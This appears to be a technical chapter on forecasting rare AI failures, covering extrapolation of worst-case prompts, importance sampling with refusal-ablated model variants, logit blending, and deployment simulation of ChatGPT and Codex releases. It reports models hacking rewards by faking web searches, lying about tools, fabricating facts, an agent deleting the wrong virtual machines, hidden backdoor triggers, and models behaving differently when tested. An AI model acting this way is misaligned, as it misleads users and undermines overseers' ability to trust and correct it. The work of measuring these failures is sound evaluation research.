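The case for choosing Gumbel rests partly on an analogy with training. A model's prediction error falls in a regular way as developers train with more computing power, and trying more prompts is also a kind of optimisation. The theorem describes the limit as the number of draws grows indefinitely, so it does not guarantee that the top ten of 1,000 prompts already lie on the line.

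### A worked extrapolation

Suppose testers measure 1,000 prompts. The highest elicitation probability is 1 in 10,000 (10^-4), the tenth highest is 1 in a million (10^-6), and the eight between them fall on the line joining the two. The tenth highest of 1,000 serves as an estimate of the highest of 100, so a tenfold increase in prompts cut the size of the exponent by a third, from 6 to 4. The forecast repeats this cut for each further tenfold increase in prompts.

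| Number of prompts | Exponent | Highest elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 | 4 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 2.67 | about 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 | 1.78 | about 1 in 60 |

The worst prompt in 100,000 should therefore produce the behaviour about 1.7% of the time. If the model answers each of the 100,000 prompts once, adding up the whole forecast tail gives a chance of a little over 10% that at least one of them produces it. Jones and colleagues also found in their data that the total risk could be high even though no single prompt was likely to produce the behaviour.

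The result depends heavily on a few measurements. If the top prompt's measured rate had been 3 in 100,000 instead of 10 in 100,000, and the other prompts had fallen on the new line, the forecast for 100,000 prompts would drop from 1.7% to 0.3%.

### How close the forecasts came

To check the method, Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 prompts on each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. They split these into test sets of 100 to 1,000 prompts and larger sets of 10,000 to 90,000 that simulated deployment. For total risk, they resampled prompts to simulate deployments of up to 500,000. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their base models, all now old. In a separate experiment, they wrote 100,000 system prompts for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and asked it two-option questions, such as whether it would accept being shut down for an update.

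The table shows their average errors as factors, converted from the logarithmic scale they used. The simpler method fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten.

| Forecast | Typical error, top-ten method | Typical error, bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability on a dangerous topic | 47-fold | 235-fold |
| Share of prompts above a chosen elicitation probability | 6-fold | 4,500-fold |
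| Chance of at least one harmful response, from 1,000 test prompts | 19-fold | 330-fold |
| Share of system prompts that lead to a misaligned choice | 11-fold | 12,500-fold |

Using the top ten is clearly better, but a 47-fold error is far too large for a guarantee like "at most 10 in 100,000". The paper also reports that 86% of forecasts from 900 prompts to 90,000 came within a factor of ten, which looks better, but the share across its main experiment was 72%. Given the size of the average error, some of the other forecasts there must have missed by well over a hundredfold. Forecasts of the worst prompt were too low 34% of the time using the top ten, compared with 72% using the bell curve. The lower rate is reassuring for safety, but it also means the method tends to overestimate.

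A smaller experiment used a more realistic measure. The team sampled 100 to 500 responses from Claude 3.5 Haiku for each of 10,000 prompts and counted the share that contained a key term. Forecasts for the worst prompt were typically off by a factor of 1.5, compared with a factor of 3 for the assumption that deployment would be no worse than the test. However, these probabilities were much higher than in the main experiment, which left less room for large underestimates. If a prompt produces a key term half the time, a forecast 47 times too low would put the rate at about 1%.

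The method gives an extrapolation without a confidence level, and Jones and colleagues list uncertainty estimates as future work. They also drew test and deployment prompts from the same source, so the measured errors don't include the effect of users or attackers changing what they ask. A more basic problem is that the worst deployment prompts may belong to a different population from the top ten in the test, in which case the line could fit those ten perfectly and still give the wrong answer.

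### Sampling from a less safe variant

For rare responses to a single prompt, testers can use importance sampling, a standard method for estimating small probabilities. They sample from a variant of the model that misbehaves more often, then give each response a weight to correct for the change. Let P(y|x) be the probability that the original model gives response y to prompt x, and Q(y|x) the probability that the variant does. Let h(y) be 1 if the grader flags the response and 0 otherwise. With k responses sampled from the variant, the estimate is

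p̂(x) = (1/k) × Σ h(y_i) × P(y_i|x) / Q(y_i|x)

Suppose the original model makes a false claim once in 100,000 rollouts and the variant makes it in half of its rollouts. If the variant is 50,000 times as likely as the original to produce each rollout containing the claim, each of those rollouts has a weight of 0.00002. About 250 of 500 samples from the variant contain the claim, so the estimate is 250 × 0.00002 / 500, or 1 in 100,000. Sampling the original model directly would take 100,000 rollouts on average to produce one case.

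The estimate is unbiased, meaning that its average over many repetitions equals the true probability. This holds only if the variant can produce every harmful response that the original can, since a response with no chance of appearing in the sample can't be counted.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, applied the method to complete responses from five open-weight models with 1 to 14 billion weights. They first showed that the usual test of one response per request can miss both harmful behaviour and differences between models. When Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B always chose the most likely next token, each complied with 1.6% of 313 harmful requests. Over 10,000 random samples per request, Llama complied at least once with 74% of the requests and Qwen with 64%.

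To build the variants, the team altered the models' internal activations (the numbers a network computes while it processes text) to make refusal less likely. If a variant differs too much from the original, it produces harmful responses that the original would almost never give, and the weights become erratic. The team therefore mixed some of the original's token probabilities into the variant's and let the original take over after the first part of a response. They tuned these settings on a tenth of the requests.

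With 1,000 samples per request, most estimates agreed well with those from 10,000 direct samples. Angell and colleagues report that they needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples overall, and could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 with only 500. The reduction was largest for the rarest behaviours. The method also worked for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and invented facts, though the team tested each on only 20 prompts, with two models.

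The smallest estimates are much less certain. For one request to Microsoft's Phi-4, the method gave a probability of 5 in a trillion. Taking 10,000 direct samples cannot distinguish that from 1 in a million. The main comparison also left out every request for which direct sampling had found no harmful response, where an estimate would be most useful.

Importance sampling can also fail without visible warning. Suppose a model can make a false claim in two ways. The original model uses the first way once in a million rollouts, and the variant uses it in half of them. The second way is more common in the original, at 1 in 10,000, but the variant uses it only once in 100,000. A tester who takes 1,000 samples from the variant has a 99% chance of never seeing the second way. The estimate is then about 1 in a million, which is a hundred times too low but looks very stable because hundreds of samples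 support it. In the remaining 1% of cases, a single response with a weight of 10 raises the estimate to 1 in 100. The estimates average to the correct rate over many repetitions, even though almost every one of them is badly wrong.

Mixing in the original model limits this problem for short responses. If the original contributes half of each token's probability, each token can at most double the weight. Over 20 tokens, the weight can still grow by a factor of about a million. Turning the estimate into an upper bound would require a usefully low cap on the weights, and Angell and colleagues do not claim one. They tested single-turn answers from models that don't reason before responding, so the method remains untested on agents that produce thousands of tokens.

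Even a perfect estimate applies only to one exact wording. Angell and colleagues had another model write 25 rewordings of each of 309 requests, without trying to make them more effective, and the estimates changed by several orders of magnitude. For one request, the estimate for Qwen2.5 was zero with the original wording and 14% with a rewording. When they sampled 100 responses from Llama 3.1 8B to each of 100 requests, 11% of the original wordings produced a harmful response, compared with 61% of the rewordings with the highest estimates. A developer who wants to know how often a product will misbehave therefore has to combine estimates over many prompts.

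The team also used 30% of the rewordings to predict the highest probabilities among the other 70%. The predictions were close, but the split was random, so different rewordings of the same request could appear in both groups. They also read the probabilities directly from the observed distribution, so they would estimate zero risk of a prompt worse than the worst one in the sample. Jones and colleagues' line doesn't have this limit, and Angell and colleagues suggest that their own estimates could replace the fixed sentences in that method.

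### Following a trend between two models

A variant can also be useful without any weights. In May 2026, Pernice and Aranguri proposed Logit Path Extrapolation in *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts*. They started with Qwen 3 4B, a small open-weight model, and a version of it whose tendency to refuse had been removed. A logit is the raw score that a model gives each possible next token before converting the scores into probabilities. By blending the two sets of logits, they created a series of intermediate models:

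blended logits = α × original + (1 - α) × variant

The blend behaves like the variant when α is 0 and like the original when α is 1. Harmful compliance is common when α is near 0 and becomes rarer as α rises. The procedure starts at α = 0.95 and goes down in steps of 0.05, with 10 rollouts at each step, until the blended model complies at least half the time. It then goes back up with more rollouts at each step and stops when the model complies in none of them. It fits a straight line to the logarithm of the compliance rate and extends the line to α = 1.

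Suppose a fit uses three steps with 100 rollouts each, and the model complies 10 times at α = 0.6, 3 times at 0.65 and once at 0.7. The fitted line gives a compliance rate of about 1 in 100,000 for the original model. If the model had complied twice at the last step instead of once, the estimate would be about 14 times higher. The stopping rule probably also biases the estimate upward, since a step with a very low true rate enters the fit only if it happens to produce a compliant response.

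Pernice and Aranguri took 200 harmful prompts from HarmBench, a standard test set, and kept those that the original model never complied with in 100 rollouts. They split these prompts by whether the model complied at least once in 100,000 rollouts, then tested how well each method could tell the two groups apart. Logit Path Extrapolation did as well as direct sampling with up to 30 times fewer rollouts, and better than importance sampling. However, their importance sampling drew directly from the variant, without the mixing and tuning that Angell and colleagues used to control the weights.

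The 30-fold saving is based on AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen prompt from the riskier group receives a higher estimate than one from the safer group. AUROC depends only on the order of the estimates, so it would be the same if every estimate were a thousand times too low. The result supports using the method to decide which prompts to test further, but it does not show that the estimated rates are accurate enough for a guarantee.

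The method extrapolates, and no theory requires the line to be straight. Pernice and Aranguri observed the trend in this pair of models and warn that it may not hold elsewhere. If compliance fell faster close to the original model, the estimate would be too high, which wastes effort but is fairly safe. If compliance levelled off because the original model had some other way of complying, the estimate would be too low, and the points used for the fit might show no sign of it.

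### Moving the sample towards rare prompts

Researchers can also apply importance sampling to prompts, by drawing them from a distribution in which the rare ones are common. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) reports an early test of this at the Alignment Research Center, where the task was to estimate how often a model would produce a given token next. The prompts were random strings of, for example, Python tokens or English words, and the models were very small, with one, two or four layers. The models always chose the most likely next token, so each prompt had a fixed response and all the rarity came from the prompts.

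The team ran each model about 4.3 billion times per type of prompt to find each token's true probability, and chose tokens with probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. They then allowed each method only 65,536 runs, too few for direct sampling to find most of the tokens even once. Importance sampling did best. It used the model's gradients, which show how changing the prompt would affect the output, to find prompts that favoured the token. Second came methods that extrapolated from the model's internal activations, which belong with the attempts to calculate rare events from a network's weights.

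The raw estimates were often zero, because the search had found no prompt that produced the token. Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's results with a formula fitted to the true probabilities before scoring them. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, object that nobody would know those probabilities in practice. They propose a score that can handle zeros and lets the user choose how much more heavily to penalise underestimates than overestimates.

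How heavily a score penalises underestimates can change which method does best. Wu and Hilton's score gives a penalty of 6.7 to an estimate ten times too low and 1.4 to one ten times too high. Parulekar and Liu's method, which also works on internal activations, did better than an older one on two of three models when the score penalised both kinds of error about equally. When it penalised underestimates much more, the older method could do better because it tended to overestimate. That tendency is useful for setting an upper bound on a dangerous behaviour, but only if testers know how reliable it is.

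*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that needs no access to the model's internals. The method requires a behaviour that comes in degrees, and the paper applies it to very long responses and repetitive ones. Its system, RareTrap, turns random numbers into 40-token prompts and sends them to the model. It keeps the 10% of prompts that came closest to producing the behaviour, generates similar prompts that come at least as close, and repeats the process. The final estimate is the product of the shares of prompts that survived each stage.

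For Qwen3-14B, for example, the longest tenth of the first 1,000 responses had at least 330 tokens. In the next set, which contained only responses of at least 330 tokens, the longest tenth had at least 562. In the third set, 39.4% reached 20,000 tokens, the length that counted as a failure. The estimated failure rate was therefore 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.394, or about 0.4%, from 2,800 prompts. Direct sampling with 2,800 prompts would have produced about 11 failures, so the method helped only modestly here. It helped more for Claude Sonnet 4.6, where 3,700 prompts gave an estimate of about 3 in 10,000 and direct sampling with as many prompts would have produced only one failure on average.

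These rates describe an artificial distribution of prompts. Eshra and colleagues use the token map of a second model to turn random numbers into text, and the choice of that model can make a large difference. Nemotron Nano 9B's rate of overlong responses was 54.5% with its own token map and 0.9% with one from a small Qwen model. The researchers warn against reading the results as rates in deployment. Even for the artificial prompts, the estimates have no upper bound, and the team compared them with direct sampling in only four cases. The results agreed in those cases, and the team claims accuracy only for the range of rates they covered.

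RareTrap works because longer responses tend to lead towards extremely long ones. If other failures start from prompts with short, normal responses, the first stages discard those prompts, and the final estimate can look precise while leaving those failures out.

### A trigger without warning signs

All these methods need some trace of the behaviour in the cases they can sample. Suppose the assistant invents a search result whenever a prompt contains a particular product code, which appears in one prompt in 50,000. On all other prompts, it behaves as in the worked extrapolation.

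A test set of 1,000 prompts has a 98% chance of containing no product code. If it contains none, the ten highest scores give the same forecast as before, 1.7% for the worst of 100,000 prompts. But there is an 86% chance that at least one of those 100,000 prompts contains the code and produces the false claim every time. Importance sampling and Logit Path Extrapolation could estimate the rate correctly for every prompt in the test set without revealing the trigger. If half of the code had no effect, RareTrap would have nothing to guide its search, since no prompt would come closer to the failure than any other.

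The simple bound from clean trials still holds. If the 1,000 test responses contain no false claims, testers can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 0.3%. The bound is loose, since the true rate is far lower, but it doesn't assume that rare prompts resemble common ones. Testers would need about 150,000 prompts to have a 95% chance of including the trigger at least once.

Wu and Hilton discuss a more worrying version, in which a model looks for signs that it has been deployed and behaves well only in training. Testers could in principle use a context distribution wide enough to give every possible real input some probability, then estimate how often the model would do something catastrophic. They might have to make this estimate without finding a single example of the catastrophic behaviour.

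It is sometimes possible to estimate the probability of an output without being able to find an input that produces it. SHA-256, a standard function that scrambles any input into 256 bits, is an example. Nobody can feasibly search for an input that produces a chosen output, but treating the function as random gives that output an estimated probability of 1 in 2^256. This works because the function has no known pattern that favours one output over another. A hidden trigger in a model is such a pattern, so an estimate that treats the model's internals as random could miss it, as tests can.

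## Forecasting behaviour in use and checking the forecast after release

Extrapolation and importance sampling estimate the rate of a behaviour before release, but neither method can show whether its estimate was right. Once the model is in use, the developer can count how often the behaviour occurs. A forecast is checkable if the developer states the rate before seeing how the model behaves in use, measures the actual rate afterwards with the same grader, and scores the forecast by a rule chosen in advance.

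Suppose a developer forecasts 10 false tool claims per 100,000 turns, and the grader later flags 14 per 100,000 in real conversations. The forecast was too low by a factor of 1.4. Using the same grader for the forecast and the check makes the comparison fair, but it hides the grader's mistakes, because they distort both numbers alike.

### Replaying old conversations

The largest published test of such forecasts is OpenAI's work on deployment simulation from June 2026. Williams and colleagues describe five steps:

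1. Pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to that message and delete everything after it.
2. Have the unreleased model write the next reply, in a setting as close as possible to the real product.
3. Run an automated audit over the new replies to look for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. Add anything important to the list, fix the grader's instructions for each behaviour, and count. The share of flagged replies is the forecast.
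5. After release, run the same graders on real conversations with the new model. Check whether the list missed anything, whether each rate moved in the predicted direction, and how close the numbers were.

The new model writes only one reply per conversation, so the simulation does not show how users would react to that reply. The team simulated several turns in early experiments and found no meaningful improvement.

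The study covers about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, about 700,000 of them with GPT-5.4 and about 200,000 each with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. With four models, the team could make three sets of forecasts, each from one model to the next. It made those for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 in retrospect, so only the GPT-5.4 forecasts, which covered 20 kinds of misbehaviour, were a real test.

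Even these forecasts were not quite finished before release. The team registered a first set on 6 March 2026, then made the simulation more realistic after GPT-5.4 came out and registered new numbers on 20 April. It began looking at the outcomes on 21 April. By then the conversations it was forecasting were more than three weeks old, so outsiders have to trust that nobody had looked earlier.

### Two ways to score a rare event

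The simpler score is the multiplicative error, the larger of forecast/observed and observed/forecast. To avoid dividing by zero, Williams and colleagues add 0.5 to every count and 1 to every total.

For their registered tests they used the log score, which asks how surprising the outcome would be to someone who believed the forecast. If the forecast is p and K of N turns show the behaviour, the penalty per turn is

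-[K log p + (N - K) log(1 - p)] / N

The best possible forecast still gets some penalty. For rare behaviours, the extra penalty from a wrong forecast, per 100,000 turns, is close to

observed × log(observed/forecast) + forecast - observed

with both rates per 100,000 and natural logarithms. A forecast of zero for something that then happens gets an infinite penalty. This fixes the weakness of the Brier score, which barely distinguishes a forecast of zero from the true rate.

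The log score has its own bias, however, because it penalises the same proportional error more heavily when a behaviour is common. A forecast of half the observed rate loses 1.9 points if the observed rate is 10, but 58 points if it is 300. An average over many behaviours therefore depends mostly on the common ones, even if they are harmless.

### Which way the rates moved

OpenAI compared the simulation with its older test set, the real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. The comparison covers nine kinds of prohibited content over three releases, or 27 changes. In 13 of them, the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of those 13 cases (92%), and the older prompts did so in seven (54%). When OpenAI also included misaligned actions such as lying about tools, which the older prompts do not cover, the simulation was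 right for 84% of the behaviours that changed this much.

The simulation's one wrong forecast was for sexual content in GPT-5.2. It predicted that the rate would fall by about a third, but the rate rose by two thirds.

The simulation's lead over the older prompts comes from five cases, three of them about extremism. No model gave an unsafe response to any of the older extremism prompts, so the result for that category could only be "no change". The simulation did detect changes, but on very little evidence. For GPT-5.1 it forecast a rise in extremist content from 0.7 to 1.3 per 100,000, a difference of one flagged reply in a sample of about 200,000.

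Across all 27 changes, including the small ones, the simulation was right 20 times and the older prompts were right 16 times. This comparison is fairer for someone deciding whether to release a model, because nobody knows beforehand which rates will change by a factor of 1.5.

### A hard baseline to beat

A method that takes much less work is to assume that the new model will misbehave exactly as often as the last one. Before seeing the outcomes, the team registered the hypothesis that the simulation would have a better average log score than this simpler method. The data did not support the hypothesis (p = 0.66). If neither method had an advantage, a result at least this favourable to the simulation would occur about two times in three.

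The table shows eight of the 20 behaviours, with rates per 100,000 turns. The final column is the simulation's log penalty minus the log penalty for the last release's rate, scaled to 100,000 turns. A positive number means the simulation did worse.

| Behaviour | Simulation | GPT-5.2 rate | Observed, GPT-5.4 | Difference in penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated facts | 127.2 | 267.7 | 322.3 | +99.6 |
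| Calculator hacking | 1.7 | 11.0 | 35.2 | +57.0 |
| Conceals uncertainty | 339.0 | 244.0 | 246.8 | +13.8 |
| Harassment | 36.5 | 56.0 | 63.4 | +7.6 |
| Extremism | 1.3 | 0.9 | 4.6 | -1.4 |
| Hate | 25.1 | 17.9 | 39.0 | -6.0 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 22.6 | 45.0 | 17.6 | -10.3 |
| Lying about tools | 198.2 | 65.0 | 206.8 | -97.4 |

The simulation did best at forecasting how often the model lies about tools. That rate more than tripled, and the forecast was within 5% of it. But the simulation's loss on fabricated facts, where the model presents something as true although its own reasoning indicates otherwise, was about as large as its gain on lying about tools. The forecast for extremism was too low by a factor of 3.5, but this hardly affects the total.

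Williams and colleagues point out that the simulation did better where it mattered, on the larger changes in rate. It came closer to the true rate than the old rate did for eight of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but for only three of the other nine. They attribute this to a fixed bias in the simulation, which does the most damage when the true rate has barely changed. The explanation is reasonable, but a developer can't tell which group a behaviour belongs to until after release.

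The paper also reports a correlation of 0.91, on a logarithmic scale, between forecast and observed rates over 60 pairs of behaviour and release. Much of this correlation comes from the fact that some behaviours are always far more common than others. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for a forecast that repeats the GPT-5.2 rates. Both forecasts have a median error of about a factor of 1.5.

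A second registered hypothesis was that the simulation would beat rates estimated from the older prompts. The team converted scores on those prompts into rates by fitting a line for each behaviour through the results of the three earlier models. The simulation had the better log score for six of the nine kinds of content (p = 0.047). However, the team had corrected an error in the baseline after seeing the outcomes, and says the result should not count as confirmation.

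Another correction shows how sensitive these averages are to a single entry. Because of a copying error, the April registration listed GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7. With the wrong number, the comparison with the last release's rates slightly favoured the simulation (p = 0.20). Correcting that entry alone raised p to 0.66. The team disclosed the error and reports only the corrected analysis in its main results. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* gives the 92% and the 54% but omits the failed comparison.

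### Calculator hacking

The worst forecast was for what OpenAI calls calculator hacking, in which the model uses its browser tool to do arithmetic and then acts as though it had searched the web. A user who asks for a loan repayment might get the right number but wrongly believe the model had looked something up. OpenAI classes this as reward hacking, meaning behaviour that earns credit in training without doing what the developer wanted. It first appeared in GPT-5.1, where OpenAI says it was the most frequent misaligned behaviour in the study.

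It is also the best evidence for the audit in step 3. The team later simulated GPT-5.1's release, ran the audit and found calculator hacking, so the method would have exposed the behaviour before any user encountered it. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that one fairly common behaviour is limited evidence for judging an audit.

For GPT-5.4, the team registered a claim that no new misaligned behaviour would occur about 2.9 or more times per 100,000 turns. A behaviour at that rate would appear about 20 times in 700,000 turns, with a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than 10 times. If there are at most 10 such behaviours, the chance that at least one of them appears fewer than 10 times is at most 5%. The audit of real conversations found nothing new. This conclusion assumes that the audit detects every behaviour that appears at least 10 times, which the team could not test.

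Calculator hacking was already on the list, so only its rate had to be forecast. The simulation predicted a fall from 11.0 per 100,000 in GPT-5.2 to 1.7 in GPT-5.4. The rate instead rose to 35.2, 21 times the forecast.

Sampling error cannot explain a miss this large. In about 200,000 replies, a rate of 1.7 per 100,000 corresponds to about three flagged replies, which gives a Clopper-Pearson interval of 0.3 to 4.4 per 100,000. The observed rate was eight times the upper end. The interval correctly described GPT-5.4 in the simulator, but the model evidently behaved differently there than it did in use.

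### Simulator or users?

A forecast can fail because the simulator differs from the real product or because people have started sending different prompts. Williams and colleagues separated these causes by rerunning the simulation after release, this time with GPT-5.4 answering prompts from its own conversations. Any difference between the new result and the real rate comes from the simulator, while any difference between the new result and the original forecast comes from the change in prompts.

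Suppose the real rate of a behaviour is 30 per 100,000, the original forecast from old prompts was 20, and rerunning the simulator on new prompts gives 10. The simulator underestimates the rate by a factor of three, but using the old prompts doubles the estimate, so the forecast is too low by a factor of only 1.5. Because errors can partly cancel in this way, an accurate forecast is weak evidence that the simulator is accurate.

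In the GPT-5.4 study, the simulator caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect simulator, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The team suspects the simulator erred mainly because it generated replies with different software from the live product, a problem the team says it has since fixed. It is encouraging that the simulator caused most of these errors, because engineers can improve it but can't know in advance what users will ask.

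The factor of 2.5 comes from a period in which people used successive versions of ChatGPT for broadly similar things. Williams and colleagues warn against taking it as evidence about a release that gives the model major new abilities or tools. They drew prompts from a long stretch of past conversations and now think the most recent conversations may have been a better choice.

### Agents that change things

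Replaying a coding agent's work is much harder than replaying a chat, because the agent may call tools hundreds of times, edit files and contact other computers. The files and services it used may be gone two months later. Running an unreleased model on live systems could cause the damage that the forecast is meant to anticipate.

OpenAI uses another language model to simulate the agent's tools. When the agent runs a command, the simulator writes a response the command might have produced. Williams and colleagues tested it on about 120,000 records of OpenAI employees' work with Codex, the company's coding agent. They gave the simulator the original conversation, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool calls and responses, and read-only access to network services.

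To test realism, OpenAI showed GPT-5.4 one real and one simulated continuation of the same task and asked which was real. GPT-5.4 picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time without the extra material and 49.5% of the time with all of it, which is close to chance. When GPT-5.4 repeated its own work in the simulator, the rates of misbehaviour also roughly matched, and OpenAI describes the differences as just about within the error bars.

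These tests are easiest to pass when the new model behaves much like the old one, because the simulator can then reuse the recorded responses. A model that misbehaves in a new way will probably depart from the recording, and the simulator then has to generate new responses. The realism result also depends on the judge. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the newer GPT-5.6 Sol, acting as judge, mistook the simulated version for the real one 42% of the time.

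The same document contains the closest thing to a confirmed forecast for agents. The simulation predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol would take more severity 3 actions than GPT-5.5. Severity 3 covers misbehaviour that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. OpenAI saw increases of similar size when it monitored its own staff's use of the model. In one case, a user had authorised the model to delete three virtual machines. The model could not find them, so it deleted work on three others.

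OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a simulation on more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks. Astra, the next flagship model, received about half as many flags for higher-severity misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. The simulation predicts how the two models' rates of misbehaviour compare when OpenAI's employees use them, but customers may give their agents quite different work.

### Without access to private conversations

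Only the developer has recent conversations with its own product. To find out what an outside auditor could do, Williams and colleagues repeated the exercise with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its users had agreed to publication in return for free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The team had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each write the final reply in 100,000 of these conversations.

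Forecasts from public WildChat conversations were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private conversations. The WildChat forecasts were right about which of two models would misbehave less in 63.9% of comparisons, where guessing would give 50%. An auditor could use WildChat to find out roughly which problems are common, but could check a claim such as "at most 10 in 100,000" only if the true rate were far from the limit.

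Outsiders also lack access to the model's private reasoning, which OpenAI's graders read when they look for misaligned behaviour. Without the reasoning, the average error for those behaviours rose from 2.5 to 3.1, a difference that could be due to chance. All these figures are for OpenAI's models on a dataset built from OpenAI's product. The team does not know whether WildChat would work as well for another company's assistant.

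### Scorecards in later system cards

The fifth step, checking the forecast, has proved hard to keep up. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (April 2026) forecast that about 56 in 100,000 turns would violate the company's harassment policy. It described the method as experimental and said its biases were sometimes significant. By the GPT-5.6 card in July, OpenAI had changed the simulation so much that it could not fairly compare the GPT-5.5 forecasts with what had happened. The company said it would prioritise such checks in future cards.

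The July card forecasts 8.6 harassment violations per 100,000 turns for GPT-5.6 Sol. The earlier figure of 56 came from a different version of the procedure, so the drop is not clear evidence of a large improvement. Both figures are for the model without OpenAI's filters, so users should see fewer violations than either figure suggests.

OpenAI has also switched to forecasting how a new model's behaviour will differ from the old one's. The GPT-5.6 card compares simulations of the two models, which cancels the simulator's errors only if they affect both models in the same way. It predicts, for instance, about 40% more prohibited sexual content than GPT-5.5 (0.07% of turns, up from 0.05%) and about 30% fewer false claims of finished work. The card identifies changes using a significance threshold of 0.1, with no correction for testing many behaviours, so roughly one in ten unchanged behaviours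 could still appear to have changed.

The card reports that when GPT-5.5 answered prompts from its own recent conversations, the simulated rates differed from the real ones by a median factor of 1.2 for prohibited content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour. These figures exclude the effect of changes in what users ask, so they are not forecast errors. The same simulation showed no calculator hacking in GPT-5.6 Sol. Given the GPT-5.4 forecast, that result needs checking against real conversations before anyone relies on it.

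### How far the forecasts are calibrated

Williams and colleagues did not give confidence levels for their forecasts. Of their 20 forecasts for GPT-5.4, 15 were within a factor of two of the observed rate and 19 were within a factor of five. A developer could therefore give each forecast a range from one-fifth to five times the predicted rate, with roughly 95% confidence.

For lying about tools, that range would run from 40 to 990 per 100,000, whereas sampling error alone, in 200,000 replies, would give about 180 to 220. The wider range is the better one to report because it includes the errors that actually occurred, but it is too wide for most guarantees. The evidence for it is also weak. All 20 forecasts used the same simulator in the same weeks, so one fault could affect many of them, and nobody has yet tested the factor of five on a release that was not used to set it.

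The forecasts also erred more often in the unsafe direction. Twelve of the 20 were too low, including eight of the 11 for prohibited content and sensitive conversations. Someone who wants an upper bound should therefore allow for more error above the forecast than below it.

OpenAI also does not expect the method, at the scale of its experiments, to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. Developers could in principle combine it with the sampling methods for rare events, and the team proposes this as future work.

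### Predicting single tasks

A forecast rate is an estimate of how many replies will go wrong, not which ones. For ordinary failures, where the model tries to do a task and gets it wrong, researchers can also predict whether it will succeed on a particular task. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) do this in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* by describing tasks and models on the same scales. They use 18 written rubrics to rate a task's demands, such as how much it requires a particular kind of knowledge or reasoning. They then derive the model's ability profile from its results on tasks with known demands.

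In a simplified version with one scale, a model's ability is the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time. Suppose an assistant has an ability of 3 in logical reasoning, and each additional level of demand divides its odds of success by four. It should solve 80% of tasks at level 2 and 20% at level 4. With several scales, a statistical model learns how the demands combine.

Zhou and colleagues built profiles for 15 language models from 63 kinds of task. Predictors that used the demand ratings forecast success on individual items better than predictors that used only the task's text. The advantage was greatest on kinds of task, and whole test sets, that the predictor had not seen, probably because a new task can make familiar demands even when it looks unlike anything in the training data.

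Unlike deployment simulation, predictions for individual requests allow a product to turn away those that are likely to fail. An operator with a record of what users ask can also combine these predictions to forecast an overall failure rate. But the rubrics measure difficulty, and an assistant may falsely claim to have searched the web even when the request is easy. For example, it may be able to report that a search timed out but still say that the search found nothing.

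## When the new context differs from the tested one

A bound or forecast applies to one distribution of contexts, and users rarely keep to it. A distribution shift is a difference between the contexts in which developers tested a model and those in which people use it. In OpenAI's study of GPT-5.4, changes in ordinary chat traffic alone would have made the worst forecast wrong by a factor of about 2.5. Other kinds of shift can cause much larger errors.

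The mildest kind of difference is a new mix of familiar inputs. Suppose the assistant from the tool example falsely claims to have searched in 1% of turns where the search times out, and never otherwise. If 1% of test turns time out, the overall rate of false claims is 10 in 100,000 turns. If the search service becomes less reliable and 5% of turns time out, the rate rises to 50 in 100,000, even though the assistant handles each kind of turn as before.

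New kinds of input, such as uploaded contracts or messages in a language missing from the test set, are harder to deal with because the test results contain nothing about them. New tools and powers also create new ways to fail. An assistant that can send email may falsely claim to have sent a message, and tests of its search tool could not have measured how often this happens.

Some users deliberately search for failures, so their prompts depend on the model's weaknesses. Agents, which work through a task in many steps, partly create their own inputs, since each action affects the next input. The test itself can also cause a shift if the model detects it and behaves differently than it would in ordinary use.

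### What unfamiliar traffic does to a bound

Let P be the context distribution in the test and Q the one in use. The total variation distance between them, d, is the largest difference in the probabilities they give to any set of contexts. If 1% of turns in use are of a kind that never occurred in the test, and the rest match the test, d is 0.01. With p(x) as the chance of failure in context x,

rate in use - tested rate = Σ [Q(x) - P(x)] × p(x)

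Only contexts that are more common in use than in the test add to this sum. Since p(x) is never above 1, they add at most d, so

rate in use ≤ tested rate + d

Suppose testers have an upper bound of 1 in 100,000 on an assistant's failure rate, and 1% of turns in use are unfamiliar. The bound for use is then 0.00001 + 0.01, or about 1%, a thousand times weaker. A better calculation could not lower it, because an assistant that fails on every unfamiliar turn would have a failure rate of about 1%. More testing in the old contexts would hardly help, since even a tested rate of zero leaves a bound of 1%. To guarantee at most 10 failures in 100,000 turns this way, the developer would have to show that no more than 9 turns in 100,000 are unfamiliar.

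Measuring d is also difficult. Two samples of real conversations have almost no texts in common, so a direct comparison makes d look close to 1. Testers can sort the conversations into topics and compare each topic's share of the two samples, but this misses differences within topics and so can understate d.

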